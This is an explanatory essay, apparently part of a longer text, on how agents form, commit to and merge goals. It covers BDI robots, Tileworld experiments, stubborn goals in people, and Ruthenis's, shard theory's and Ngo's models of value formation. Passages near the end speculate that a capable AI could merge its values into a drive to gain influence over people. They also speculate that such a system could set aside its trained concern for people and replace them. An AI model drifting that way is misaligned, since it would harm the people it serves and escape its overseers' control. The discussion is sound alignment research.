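The broken lift doesn't make the delivery impossible, so the robot keeps its intention and looks for another way up. It can do this because its designers have stored several plans for getting to a ward, each with a note of when it applies. The delivery plan specifies only that the robot must reach ward 6, and the robot chooses a route when it gets to that step. A patrol robot with Brooks's layers might also find its way round the lift, but nothing in it would represent ward 6 as the place to reach.

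This means-end reasoning is more limited than the woman's, however, because the robot can only choose among plans that people wrote for it. If none of them fits, it cannot proceed. A general-purpose search could build a new plan from the world-model, but it would take much more computation.

### Bold and cautious agents

The robot takes time to deliberate even when it only picks from a list, and the world can change meanwhile. Ingrand and Georgeff (1990), in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, describe handling this as one of the hardest problems in designing such systems.

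In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied how often an agent should reconsider its plans. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear. A bold agent finished its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. The cautious agent tended to do better when the world changed fast, because it detected when a hole had disappeared and could head for another.

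A simplified calculation shows how much this depends on how long thinking takes. Suppose every hole is 20 steps away and a new one appears whenever the last one fills or vanishes. The bold agent walks all 20 steps before checking whether its hole still exists. The cautious agent checks after every step, and each check takes either a tenth as long as a step or as long as a whole step. In the time it takes to walk one step, a hole has a 0.5% chance of vanishing in the slow world and a 10% chance in the fast world.

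| Holes filled in the time of 1,000 steps | Slow world | Fast world |
|---|---|---|
| Bold agent | 45 | 6 |
| Cautious agent, quick thinking | 43 | 11 |
| Cautious agent, slow thinking | 22 | 1 |

Kinny and Georgeff found that when thinking is quick, the better strategy depends on how fast the world changes. When thinking is slow, the bold agent does better whether the world changes slowly or quickly. Checking after every step doubles the time the cautious agent needs to reach a hole in the slow world, and in the fast world the delay means the hole has almost always vanished before the agent gets there.

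Martha Pollack, a computer scientist who had worked with Bratman on planning, tested commitment in a version of Tileworld that gave the agent more to think about. The agent had to watch its fuel, could build stockpiles of tiles, and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the right shape. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The agents filtered out options that conflicted with their current plans unless they looked important enough to trigger an override.

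The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every speed. Its advantage was small in the slowest world, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank again, and it was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings. Pollack explains the rise and fall by two opposing effects. In a faster world there are more options to consider and less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them helps more. But an agent in a fast world also completes fewer tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores is a bigger loss.

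Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack never found that the cautious agent did better. The override may explain part of the difference, since it let even her most committed agent respond to something important, and slower deliberation may explain the rest. Both sets of results come from an artificial grid, and how fast the world must change before commitment stops helping would be different for a real robot. Still, they show that an agent that sometimes sticks to a wrong plan can do better than one that always stops to look for a better plan.

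### Stubborn goals in people

People stick to their goals too, sometimes to the point of finishing a race on an injured leg. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue that this stubbornness, which often looks irrational, can be useful. (Their O'Reilly is Jill, not the Randall O'Reilly who holds that goals come first.)

People can become attached to a goal before investing anything in it, so the common explanation that they hate to waste what they have already invested doesn't cover every case. In one experiment that Holton and colleagues review, adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Those who learned what each goal would require only after choosing tended to keep the goal they had picked, even though they hadn't yet put any effort into it.

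Committing to a plan helps people partly for the same reason it helps the robots. Someone who decides in the morning what to cook can spend the day thinking about ingredients instead of comparing recipes. Commitment also helps people work together, since a housemate can buy half the ingredients only if the recipe won't change by the evening.

A further benefit concerns temptation, which would be a problem even if thinking were free. People often value a reward much more when it is immediate. A standard formula for this, hyperbolic discounting, is:

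V = A / (1 + kD)

In the formula V = A/(1 + kD), V is the reward's present value to a person, A is its value without delay, D is the delay, and k is the person's impatience. Suppose a home-cooked curry is worth 10 and a bag of chips 6, the curry would be ready an hour later than the chips, and k is 1 per hour. Eight hours before passing the chip shop, the person values the chips at 6/9, or about 0.67, and the curry at 10/10, or 1. At the door of the shop, the chips are worth 6 and the curry 10/2, or 5. The person will buy the chips if they reconsider there, but may walk past if they committed to the curry that morning.

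Holton and colleagues say little research has examined the computations that might protect a goal in this way. They cite an experiment in which reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognize a word for a temptation, such as "basketball". Recognizing a word more slowly is very different from resisting an actual temptation, and studies of this type have often failed to replicate.

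Goals can also supply motivation that the underlying values do not. Holton and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which people take up a sport for exercise or company but try to win once the game has started. A footballer can use the goal of scoring, but not the value of being healthy, to decide where to kick the ball. The value has produced a goal that is easier to act on and rewarding in itself. Children do something similar when they spend half an hour building a tower of blocks and knock it down as soon as they finish.

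### Holding on to a mistake

All of these benefits depend on having chosen a reasonable goal. Commitment makes people and robots ignore some reasons to change course, including some that may be good. The footballer may play on with a damaged knee, even though he took up the sport for his health. A filter that rules out the chip shop could also rule out a better meal that a friend is cooking.

Bratman recognized a version of this problem. If forming an intention gave a person a new reason to act on it, then someone could make a foolish act sensible simply by deciding to do it. He denied that intentions work like this. He thought a general habit of not reopening settled questions can be reasonable, even if it sometimes leads a person to carry out a bad plan. The bold agent can be defended in the same way from the simulation results. Both defences are limited because a habit that works well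 on average doesn't help the agent spot the cases where it works badly.

One way to spot such cases is to keep watching the current goal while ignoring the alternatives. An animal does this when it leaves a berry bush because the yield has dropped below the average for the area, without having to inspect every other bush. People seem to do something similar. In an experiment by Holton and others, participants worked towards a goal while the values of that goal and its alternatives changed. As they got further, they paid less attention to improvements in the alternatives, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. An agent using this method notices when its goal is failing, but it can miss a much better one.

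A meta-analysis that Holton and colleagues cite found that people who could detach from goals generally had less stress and fewer negative feelings. Among people at risk of depression, however, those who detached more easily had more symptoms of depression, perhaps because depression makes people give up too readily.

A robot that watches only for failure will keep pursuing a goal that no longer has a point, as long as its plan is working. Suppose the hospital robot is bringing a wheelchair to a patient who has already gone home. It hasn't delivered the chair yet, and nothing prevents it from doing so, so neither basic condition for dropping a goal applies. Cohen and Levesque's fuller definition can tie a goal to the reason for adopting it, which allows the agent to drop the delivery once it believes the patient has left, but the designer has to record the reason as well as the goal.

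Pandžić and colleagues build on this idea in a program that connects obligations to the values behind them. In their example, an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. An earlier version would help the child if its designer had ranked the rule to help above the rule to keep promises, but it didn't represent the reason for that ranking. The new version also represents each action's purpose, keeping a promise or saving a life, and can revise its intentions in light of those purposes. The designer still supplies the purposes and ranks the rules, so the agent can correct an intention that serves its values badly but can't work out what to value.

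## A model agent that turns heuristics into goals

An agent that nobody has given goals would have to find them in what it already does. *Value Formation* (Thane Ruthenis, 2022) describes how an imaginary agent could do this, starting with heuristics, none of which represents a goal, and ending up planning for a few broad goals of its own. Ruthenis calls it a toy model and applies it to both people and trained AI systems. Nobody has built this agent, so the argument depends on whether each step from one stage to the next is sound.

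### The parts of the agent

Ruthenis models the agent's world as a causal graph, a network of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is something that can vary, such as the temperature or the position of a wolf, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. At every turn, the agent observes some nodes and acts by setting the values of others. The rest of the world changes in response, and the agent gets a reward that depends on certain nodes.

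A selection process shapes the agent. It could be evolution, a brain's reward system or a neural network's training algorithm. Ruthenis assumes the process is unintelligent and **greedy**, meaning it only makes small changes that help the agent do slightly better on the next turn.

This process has already given the agent a world-model, which is a second causal graph inside the agent. It has also given the agent many heuristics, which the model writes as:

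h: Mₛ → Aₛ

Here Mₛ is some part of the world-model and Aₛ is some of the agent's possible actions. Suppose a man camping alone hears twigs crunch behind him in the dark and spins round ready for a fight. His heuristic maps the darkness, the unfamiliar forest and the noise to turning and raising his fists, but it contains nothing about why turning round is useful. Each heuristic also has an activation strength, a number for how strongly it drives the agent towards its action at that moment.

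Together the heuristics do much better than chance, for instance by earning at least half of the possible reward, but the world is too complex for fixed rules to be enough. Ruthenis therefore supposes that selection has just added **general-purpose search**, a process that takes any target state and a world-model and returns actions that would bring the state about. In simplified notation:

search(M, G) = the actions a that make |M(a) − G| smallest

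M is the world-model, G is the target values for certain nodes, and M(a) is the values M predicts for those nodes if the agent takes action a. Since the search uses predictions rather than real results, an agent with a mistaken world-model will get bad plans.

A **contextual goal** is the local outcome that one heuristic is best described as pursuing. Ruthenis writes it as a pair ⟨x, d⟩, where x is a node in the world-model and d is its target value. For the camper's heuristic, x could be "a predator can take me by surprise" and d could be "no". The heuristic contains no such pair, so the goal is implicit at this stage. The later steps are possible because the pair has the form that the search accepts as a target.

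### Searching without trying every plan

*What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that people plan by starting with the tightest constraint and leaving details for later. They don't try every possible plan, as the formula makes it sound as if the agent does. For example, a woman who needs groceries has a full calendar but a dozen shops to choose from, so she looks for a free hour first and then picks a shop near wherever she will be. She remembers that frozen food has to go straight into the freezer, so she moves the trip to the end of the day. She works out the exact route later.

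One way to find such shortcuts is to ignore most of the constraints at first. In a maze, for example, a program can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to guess which passage to try. The same method works for many different exits. Similarly, a busy person can start planning either a holiday or a shopping trip by looking for free time. Shortcuts like these depend much more on the agent's surroundings than on its goal, so a search can be efficient and still work for almost any goal.

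johnswentworth expects selection to produce search in agents that face many kinds of problem. Selection tends to favour compact machinery, and one process that accepts any target takes up less room than a separate planner for each task. Planning also breaks large problems into smaller ones. A driver going from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for a route to Sacramento, and a search that accepts any target can handle both. The argument is plausible, but it gives a reason to look for search in trained networks, which is different from finding it there.

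### Why search doesn't aim at the reward

Ruthenis gives several reasons why selection wouldn't produce the obvious design, a search aimed at whatever earns the reward. One is that the agent's world-model may not contain the right concept. Stone Age people, for instance, couldn't try to spread their genes because they didn't know genes existed.

Even if the world-model contains the concept, it lacks some of the knowledge that the heuristics hold. The camper may never have thought about what crunching twigs mean, so only his tendency to turn round reflects the fact that such noises sometimes come before an attack. If search alone chose his actions, he would lose that knowledge, along with everything else he knows how to do without knowing why.

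A greedy process would never accept such a loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the heuristics earn 50 points out of 100. A search aimed directly at the reward would earn only 30 at first, because it lacks the knowledge built into the heuristics, but 90 after long development. A human designer might accept the initial drop to reach 90. A greedy process would keep the heuristics, because 30 is less than 50.

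Describing the reward inside the agent could also take many changes, and selection would not favor the early ones, because the search would contribute nothing until most of them were in place. The search therefore needs another target that is available immediately and helps at least a little, which the heuristics can provide.

### Heuristics use the search

The world-model is one of two parts of the agent that already have a consistent format the search can work with. According to Ruthenis, it started as pieces of knowledge inside separate heuristics, with one recognizing cats and another mice. Pooling them improved the agent's predictions, because knowing that a cat is present helps predict whether mice are too.

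The other is a shared channel for activation strengths, which the agent needs because its heuristics often conflict. If one pushes the camper to run with a strength of 40 and another pushes him to stay by the fire with a strength of 8, he runs. The strengths have no common scale, so a heuristic whose strength never drops below 30 always overrides one whose strength never rises above 10.

The search can't read anything else about the heuristics, so it gets a hunch that running would be good, but not the reason. But a small change is enough to let a heuristic influence the search, and Ruthenis describes three places where this can happen. A heuristic can set the target, as when someone in pain can think only about how to stop it. It can bias the search while it runs, as when someone who is afraid of flying never seriously considers a plan that includes a flight. It can also override the result,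 as when someone staggers back from a sudden threat, whatever they had planned to do.

At this stage the agent does what it did before, but better. The camper, who once only spun round, can now work out where an attacker might be hiding. This is the least speculative part of the model, because people clearly do experience all three kinds of influence.

### Working out what a heuristic is for

The agent would do better still if it knew why its heuristics work. Selection could make the heuristics readable to the agent one at a time, or it could improve the agent's ability to interpret them. Ruthenis expects improving that ability to be quicker, since one improvement helps with every heuristic, but notes that this may depend on how the training works.

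To understand a heuristic, the agent tracks when it fires, which other heuristics fire with it, and what happens afterwards. The agent can also test the heuristic in imagined situations. The camper might picture hearing the same noise at noon, or in his own garden, and notice that he no longer feels alarmed. People use thought experiments to examine their moral instincts in much the same way.

The goal an agent recovers from a heuristic depends on what the heuristic deals with, which may be only a step towards the reward. Suppose selection favoured an agent because winning at chess brought it food. Its chess heuristics would deal with pieces and checkmate, not food, so it would recover the goal of winning at chess. In this way, an agent's explicit goals can come to differ from what selection rewarded.

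In a reply to a reader, Ruthenis uses the noise in the forest to show what the agent gains. Once the camper has put his heuristic into words, as "be on guard if you hear noises like that at night", he can use it before he hears anything. He can pitch his tent away from a waterfall, which would drown out footsteps, and he can teach the rule to his children. The camper then asks why the rule makes sense and decides that it keeps predators from surprising him. Once avoiding such surprises is his goal, he can also watch for strange smells and movement in the tall grass, which the original heuristic didn't cover. In a forest where he is sure there are no predators, he can ignore the alarm.

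This is inverse planning again, with the same weakness, since several goals would fit what the camper does. Ruthenis picks one for the example, and the agent cannot check its answer against the heuristic's real origin.

Once the recovered goals are in the world-model, the agent can use one run of the search to set the targets for later runs. It can plan around its own heuristics instead of being surprised by them, and it can find better ways to achieve what they were for. Ruthenis expects selection to respond by giving the search more resources and weakening the heuristics' control over it, so that explicit goals come to control action.

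### Merging many goals into a few

The agent could end up with hundreds of contextual goals, and Ruthenis thinks it would be under pressure to combine them. Checking a long list of goals before every action is slow, which could be dangerous during an attack. An agent that switches between goals will also keep undoing its own work, like the robot that walked back and forth between food and water. A list of narrow goals is little help in an unfamiliar place where none of them applies. Finally, only the goals taken together are a good guide to the reward, so selection may have built in a tendency to combine them.

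**Value compilation** combines many contextual goals into fewer, more abstract ones. Where possible, the agent does this through what Ruthenis calls conjunction. If pursuing two goals has regularly kept a third variable near a certain level, the agent concludes that this was the purpose of both goals and pursues it directly. The new goal is about as strong as the two old ones combined.

The main example is a vain man who grew up rich and likes expensive cars and silk pillows. When he thinks about what these have in common, he decides that he values things that signify high status. He still loves his cars and pillows, but now only as status symbols, so he would happily exchange them for yachts and champagne. That exchange would have made no sense to him as a child.

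Ruthenis uses "goal" and "value" interchangeably but suggests that a goal might be the form a value takes at a given moment. In that case, the man's value would be status, and his goal would be a particular yacht.

The agent can repeat the process. As in Benson-Tilsen's account, several narrow aversions might combine into the goal of avoiding death. That goal could later combine with those of making loved ones happy and gathering resources for the tribe to form a broader concern for human prosperity. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a related change, value systematization, in which an agent comes to represent old values as special cases of broader ones.

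The most doubtful part of conjunction is that the agent stops caring about the original goals. The vain man would get rid of his silk pillows if they became a sign of bad taste, but he may also have liked them for their softness, which "status" leaves out. In another of Ruthenis's examples, a woman who recoils from murder decides that her real objection is to people dying, and becomes willing to kill a serial killer. Many people would think she had misunderstood her own aversion.

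Some goals have nothing in common that could be merged. A person's taste in fruit and her opinion of the Oxford comma can remain separate, which Ruthenis calls disjunction. If two such goals compete for the same actions, the agent has to trade them off. It can do this by treating the activation strengths as penalties and choosing the plan with the lowest total.

Suppose a man wants both company and sleep. If he stays at home, his wish for company will still have a strength of 6 and his wish for sleep 0. If he stays out late, they will be 0 and 4. If he visits a friend briefly, they will be 2 and 1. The totals are 6, 4 and 3, so he should choose the short visit, which has the lowest. Ruthenis admits finding no general method for such conflicts, since some goals can be half achieved and others can't.

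Sometimes one goal always overrides another, as a concern for health might override a desire to smoke. The agent may then be able to break the losing goal into the desires behind it. If someone wanted to smoke in order to relax and feel cool, they could look for something else that does both, such as a fabulous fidget toy, which Ruthenis suggests.

### Why the order of experience matters

The result of value compilation can depend on what the agent encounters first, which Ruthenis calls path-dependence. Suppose a woman likes looking at spiders, likes reading about them, and feels an urge to flee when one is nearby, with all three tendencies equally strong. She lives in a country with few spiders, so she spends her time on pictures and articles and concludes that she likes spiders. Then she moves somewhere with many and is shocked to discover that she is afraid of them.

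She might decide that she likes spiders from a distance, or she might suppress the fear because it conflicts with something she believes about herself. If she had grown up around spiders, she might have concluded only that they are interesting but creepy.

The strengths alone can't explain this difference. If each tendency has a strength of 1, the two attractions add up to 2 and the fear is 1, whichever comes first. The order matters because she has summarized the attractions as "I like spiders" and stopped consulting them separately. When the fear arises later, she treats it as an exception to a settled conclusion.

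She could avoid this by going back to her original reactions and starting again. Ruthenis thinks this may get harder for people over time, because a compiled value can become a habit and take over the rewards that used to reinforce the original tendencies. A neural network that has finished training still has all its original heuristics, so it might be able to correct an early mistake and reach the same values whatever order it compiles them in.

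Some heuristics also affect the compilation itself. A person may refuse to follow any line of thought that ends with her hating her friends, so that she doesn't reason her way out of those friendships. Another may stop the process early and accept some inconsistency, which is how Ruthenis explains people who stick to moral rules even when breaking one would serve a broader principle. Others adopt a ready-made ideology to save effort, and their final values may have little to do with the heuristics they started with. So even a complete list of an agent's heuristics wouldn't be enough to predict its values.

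### Losing something that one values

An agent can discover that something it values isn't what it thought, or doesn't exist. Researchers call this an **ontological crisis**. An ontology is an agent's picture of what kinds of things exist.

The mild version adds detail to the agent's world-model. Someone who cares about her friends and then learns that people are made of cells can still care whether her friends are happy, without needing an opinion about how their gut bacteria are arranged. "Friend" is still a useful node in her world-model, and she now knows more about what friends are made of.

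In the severe version, the node disappears. If a religious man comes to believe that there is no God, the search has no target. Ruthenis proposes that he go back to the goals his devotion grew from. Perhaps he wanted a higher purpose and a sense of belonging, which he can look for elsewhere. Most cases fall between the two extremes. For example, someone who stops believing in souls may transfer her concern to minds, perhaps with a little anguish.

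This remedy works only if the man remembers why he became devout or still feels the original needs. If those needs fade once a compiled value has replaced them, someone who has been devout for fifty years may have little to go back to. The model neatly explains how values can survive a change of world-view, but it works best for values that an agent has held for a short time.

### What the model takes for granted

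Ruthenis lists several claims that still need proof, including that an agent's separate pieces of knowledge will merge into a single world-model, that "heuristic" refers to a real unit inside the agent, and that nothing pushes heuristics to become readable. There is also no exact description of the environments that an agent can't master without search, or of where in the agent the search would first appear.

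Ruthenis assumes that each heuristic centres on one sensible concept or a small group of them. This relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different learners tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. If the hypothesis is false, the camper's alarm might respond to a jumble of features that no simple goal would summarize. Assuming such tidy heuristics is in some tension with the argument for a unified world-model, which depends on everything being connected, because tidy heuristics need parts of the world that an agent can deal with separately.

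It is also unclear which heuristics should count as hints about values. Someone who folds blankets by habit probably has a skill, and few people would say she values folded blankets. Ruthenis hesitates over this case, then decides that every heuristic counts, although a weak one will have almost no influence.

Other writers have adopted a similar design. *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, for example, covers only AI systems that have a world-model, a general-purpose search and a process that selects the search's target. This is a reasonable way to narrow the problem, but it adds no evidence that real systems have these parts.

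### Shard theory's bargaining heuristics

Ruthenis largely accepts **shard theory**, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. A shard is an influence on decisions that reward creates and that is active only in certain situations. In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a person finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the idea of telling a joke, and in time she develops a "friendship shard".

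David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) starts earlier, with a baby who happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The taste triggers an inborn reward circuit. The circuit has no representation of lollipops, so it might strengthen whatever the brain has been doing for the last thirty seconds. This is imprecise, but over many occasions, anything that regularly helps the baby get lollipops will gain strength, while random movements won't. The baby therefore ends up with many overlapping influences on his behavior, where a more precise process might have given him one desire.

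Some shards come to include planning and a world-model as they grow, and Udell compares their interaction to a negotiation. For example, a student turns down a prestigious law school because she thinks it would make her more selfish. Her other shards together outweigh the selfish one while they still can. Most people avoid heroin for a similar reason, although they know how rewarding it would be. When the negotiation goes badly, a person may stay away from bars for weeks and then binge as soon as someone hands her a drink.

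In this account, moral philosophy is a search for a rule that is compatible with each shard in the situations that shard deals with. The shards don't constrain the rule in other situations, which may be why moral theories that agree about ordinary cases disagree so much about strange ones.

Udell thinks that perfect negotiation would look much like pursuing a single blended set of preferences, so the two accounts could predict similar behaviour in a very consistent agent. They differ over what happens to the original influences. In Ruthenis's model, the vain man stops caring about silk pillows once they no longer signify status. If he still has a pillow shard, he will keep being drawn to silk pillows whenever he sees them. A devaluation test in which status loses its value could tell the two accounts apart.

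Evidence from human learning doesn't clearly favour either account. ErisApprentice (2024), in another post, *Shard Theory*, finds that the theory fits what psychologists know about conditioning, where learning depends heavily on context. But the theory leaves out how higher-level thinking shapes what people come to value, and this influence may make values less tied to particular situations. Udell points out a related gap. As people grow older, they get better at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without any new punishment. A reward circuit that strengthens the last thirty seconds of activity can't explain that. Both points suggest that reasoning does more than serve the shards, which gives Ruthenis some support.

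### Why heuristics would lose control

In a long comment on *Value Formation*, a critic arguing from the perspective of shard theory agrees that heuristics use the search, and thinks this is probably how search develops, but sees no reason for the search to take over. If the camper's alarm can use the search to look for hiding places, a broader shard could use it to examine the other heuristics and still be in charge afterwards.

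In a revised argument, Ruthenis replied that heuristics wouldn't lose control of the agent by themselves, but selection would push the agent in that direction. An agent that aimed directly at the reward could build any heuristics it needed, so with enough time to think it should do at least as well as any fixed collection of them. It would also cope better with new surroundings. Although selection can't install that aim directly, it can give the agent a tendency to treat its heuristics as clues to a single purpose and to adopt whatever purpose it finds.

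The critic had already complained that the post relied too much on reasoning about what selection would favour, and this reply has the same problem. It shows that the finished agent would do well. But Ruthenis had earlier ruled out an equally good design because no series of small improvements led to it. The revised argument works only if each slight increase in the tendency to look for a purpose helps the agent straight away. Ruthenis says the argument is limited to small steps, but doesn't demonstrate that these particular steps would help the agent.

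Another commenter asked whether contextual goals would ever become explicit. By the time the agent could work them out, it might already be getting nearly all the reward available in training from its heuristics and search, and selection would have little left to improve. Ruthenis answered that this would happen if the training was narrow. An agent trained to make people happy in a single society can get by on the local rules of politeness. If the training keeps moving it to societies with different rules, it will do better by working out what the rules are for. This is the most useful reply in the discussion because it leads to a testable prediction, that varied training should produce explicit goals more often than narrow training does.

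The same commenter wondered why a search already aimed at one contextual goal wouldn't prevent the agent from merging that goal into something else. Ruthenis thinks most runs of the search are too narrow to interfere. For example, a man looking for a way out of a burning building isn't also planning how to keep moral philosophy from changing his fear of fire. The tendency to merge goals could also be in place before the agent is clever enough to resist it. But Ruthenis concedes that some people resist, for instance by distrusting any abstract argument about the greater good.

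### Quieting the alarm

An agent that settles conflicts by reducing the total strength of its heuristics is treating their signals as something to minimize. The critic doubts that the search would do this as an end in itself; it might be one tactic among others. The difference matters because an agent can often weaken a warning signal without removing the danger. If the camper's goal were to feel less afraid, drinking whisky would achieve it as well as finding a safer campsite would.

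The critic also doubts that signals always get stronger as things get worse. A starving person's hunger can fade, for example, and an agent that tried to minimize hunger would count that as progress. Ruthenis replies that the argument requires only that the heuristics favour some states of the world-model over others, so that the agent can work out which ones and aim for them.

That solves the whisky problem, as long as the agent treats its fear as evidence about the forest. But it weakens the method for settling conflicts. The man can know that one heuristic favours company and another favours sleep without knowing how much sleep to give up for an hour with his friend. He also needs the heuristics' strengths, which have to be at least roughly proportional to how much each outcome matters.

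A related dispute concerns the word "smallest" in the definition of search. The critic imagines wanting an ice cream within three hours. Taken literally, the best plan under the formula could be to spend all one's money hiring friends to fetch ice creams from different shops, in case one of them fails. Ruthenis answers that the time and effort of planning are part of the problem, so an agent would settle for a quick, good-enough plan when little is at stake, but admits that the formula is somewhat misleading. The answer is sensible, but the model doesn't describe how an agent would decide how much effort an ice cream deserves.

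### One goal or several

Ruthenis writes that, at the limit of optimality, everything "wants to be a wrapper-mind", meaning a mind with a fixed goal that the rest of its intelligence serves. *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022) criticizes the concept. Human values don't seem to be fixed in this way, because people revise what they care about as they learn more.

The usual argument for a single goal is that agents with inconsistent preferences can lose money for nothing. Someone who would pay a little to swap an apple for a pear, a pear for a plum, and a plum for an apple could pay three times and end up with the apple she started with. The critic accepts that agents need some way to handle trade-offs but denies that this gives them a single goal to pursue in every situation. An agent may use a consistent set of preferences only when its options conflict, such as when it must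 choose between making diamonds and eating ice cream.

When Ruthenis was asked about an agent that likes both diamonds and ice cream, he agreed that the two desires might never merge. The agent would decide how much ice cream a diamond is worth and pursue the weighted total. This is a considerable retreat from a single goal, since a fairly ordinary person with settled priorities would fit the description. Ruthenis still expects a powerful agent to push its total very far. Even an agent that wanted only a thousand ice creams might go to great lengths to make sure it got them.

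How far merging goes would matter a great deal in an AI system. Udell hopes that a system with some shards that value people, among many strange ones, would give those shards a share of the outcome as it grew more capable, and thinks even a small share could be worth a lot. Ruthenis fears that the system would decide that people were only one example of something more abstract and replace them, as the vain man replaces his car. The critic asks why a shard that values people would support a plan in which people die. Ruthenis replies that the shard would have less influence in an advanced system, and that the search would exploit any gap in that shard's concern for people to satisfy the other shards.

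Ruthenis responded to the question about resisting mergers by considering a compromise in which the system would stop merging partway, as people do when they keep a moral rule despite a clever argument against it. The system would need to merge enough to cope with unfamiliar situations but stop before it gave up the concern for people that its training had produced. Nobody in the discussion could say how to find that point.

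## Narrow values absorbed into broader ones

A child who wants to win at board games may grow into an adult who wants to achieve great things and sees those early victories as small achievements. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) names this kind of change and defines it as an agent learning to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. In Ruthenis's value compilation, the agent first has to work out what its heuristics are for, whereas Ngo starts with an agent that already has explicit values.

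### Simplicity and conservatism

Ngo models the process on the history of science. Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of Einstein's general relativity, which also covers situations where Newton's laws fail. Evolutionary theory similarly unified thousands of separate facts about animals by explaining most of their behaviour as traits that help them reproduce.

Unlike a scientist's beliefs, values don't have to fit data, so Ngo supposes that an agent simplifying its values balances simplicity against keeping the values and goals it already has, which he calls conservatism. His clearest example of putting simplicity first is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare. Utilitarians start with much the same moral feelings as everyone else but end up with one value that covers many of them, and they accept some conclusions that most people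 reject. Someone who extends her concern for her family to strangers, or who turns her separate annoyances at litter and felled trees into environmentalism, gives up much less of what she already valued than a utilitarian does.

People mostly absorb narrow values into broader ones when the values are moral. Few feel any need for a theory that unites their tastes in food, such as a liking for olives and a liking for custard.

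Whether a value is simple depends on the agent's world-model. "Doing what God wants" is a simple value for a believer, but an atheist would have to imagine a different universe to apply it. A change in world-model can therefore make an old value awkward to keep, as in an ontological crisis.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI system learns to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would now earn just as much reward, so if that value is simpler, it may replace the original one. Similarly, a person's interest in having friends can turn into devotion to three particular friends.

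### Why a capable agent might simplify its values

An agent with many separate rules can be slow to decide what to do. Ngo gives the example of religious scholars, who endlessly debate how each rule in an ancient text applies to modern life. A broad value also takes effort to apply, but the agent can store the results. A utilitarian can work out once that keeping promises usually does good, and then keep them without calculating each time.

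Ngo also expects training to push AI systems towards simpler values. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers encourage this because simple solutions work better on new tasks. Sometimes a network that seems to have stopped improving suddenly performs much better on unfamiliar examples after further training, which researchers call grokking. Ngo sums up value systematization as "grokking values". Developers might also reward a system for accurately describing its intentions before each task, which could lead it to favour intentions that are quick to describe.

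Other features of training favour conservatism. Training changes a network in small steps, and developers may want a system whose values don't change. Ngo expects the first AI systems with human-level general intelligence to be more conservative than people, because they have more capacity than a brain and less need to conserve it.

Ngo is more concerned about which values survive. A system that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might merge them into a goal of gaining influence over people. One that values obedience and human morality might merge them into a goal of doing what people would have wanted in ideal circumstances. These are illustrations, and Ngo agrees that the whole idea is very speculative.

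### Deliberate and gradual change

A person can systematize her values deliberately, by listing her moral opinions, looking for a principle that covers them and adopting it. Her values can also become more systematic without this reasoning. A nurse may decide hundreds of hard cases by intuition, and each decision may slightly alter what being honest with a patient means to her. After ten years she could be acting on a broad concern that she has never put into words.

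Training could merge an AI system's values gradually, or it could store the conclusions the system reached while weighing one goal against another. The system might also work out which new value would best unite its old ones, expecting training to make that conclusion permanent.

Gradual change doesn't always make values simpler, however. One commenter on Ngo's post compares moral judgement to chess, where players start with a few firm principles and learn more and more exceptions. Another replies that chess has a single correct systematization, which is to win the game. This difference matters because chess players can learn from wins and losses which exceptions to keep, while a person who makes an exception to a moral rule can judge it only by her other values.

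Ngo distinguishes systematizing values from "low-level" systematization, such as forming the concept of a cat after seeing a dozen cats. Everyone does the low-level kind constantly, but some people systematize their values far more than others of similar intelligence.

### When honesty and kindness conflict

An invented example shows what an agent can do when two of its values conflict. A woman tries to be honest and kind. Her grandmother knits her a hideous jumper and asks whether she likes it.

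She could let the stronger feeling win. Suppose the unkindness of telling the truth counts 5 against it, and the dishonesty of lying counts 4 against lying. Then she says she loves the jumper. If lying had felt slightly worse, at 6, she would have told the truth. Her past experience has done little to settle these numbers, because honesty and kindness usually call for the same behaviour.

She could instead add an exception, so that her rule becomes "be honest, except about presents". Or she could replace both rules with a broader value, people's wellbeing. Kindness serves wellbeing directly, and honesty usually serves it too, because people who know the truth make better decisions. Here a lie would make her grandmother happy and leave the woman itchy on a few Sundays.

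All three methods lead her to praise the jumper. Ten years later, her grandmother has dementia and asks every morning where her husband is. He died long ago. When she hears this she grieves as if for the first time, and by lunch she has forgotten.

If the woman goes by the stronger feeling, she may lie one day because she can't bear the tears, and tell the truth the next because lying to an old woman feels shabby. She will always have an answer, but it may change with things like how well she slept.

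Her exception covers only presents, so she would still have to tell her grandmother every morning that her husband is dead. She could add another exception for people who will forget the answer, but that would also allow her to lie about her grandmother's bank account, so she would need a further exception to rule that out.

If she judges by wellbeing, she says that he is out, and says it again the next day without guilt. But she would also tell a dying friend that his estranged son has forgiven him, as long as he would never find out, which her younger self would have refused to do. Ngo describes the same outcome in someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty is only a means, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

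Instead of wellbeing, she could have chosen another broader value that covered the case of the jumper, such as treating people as they would have asked to be treated when they were thinking clearly. If her grandmother had always insisted on hearing the truth, this value would favour telling her that her husband is dead. Two broad values can therefore agree in every familiar case and still conflict in a new one, and their simplicity may not help the agent choose between them.

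### Whether the agent needs to change anything

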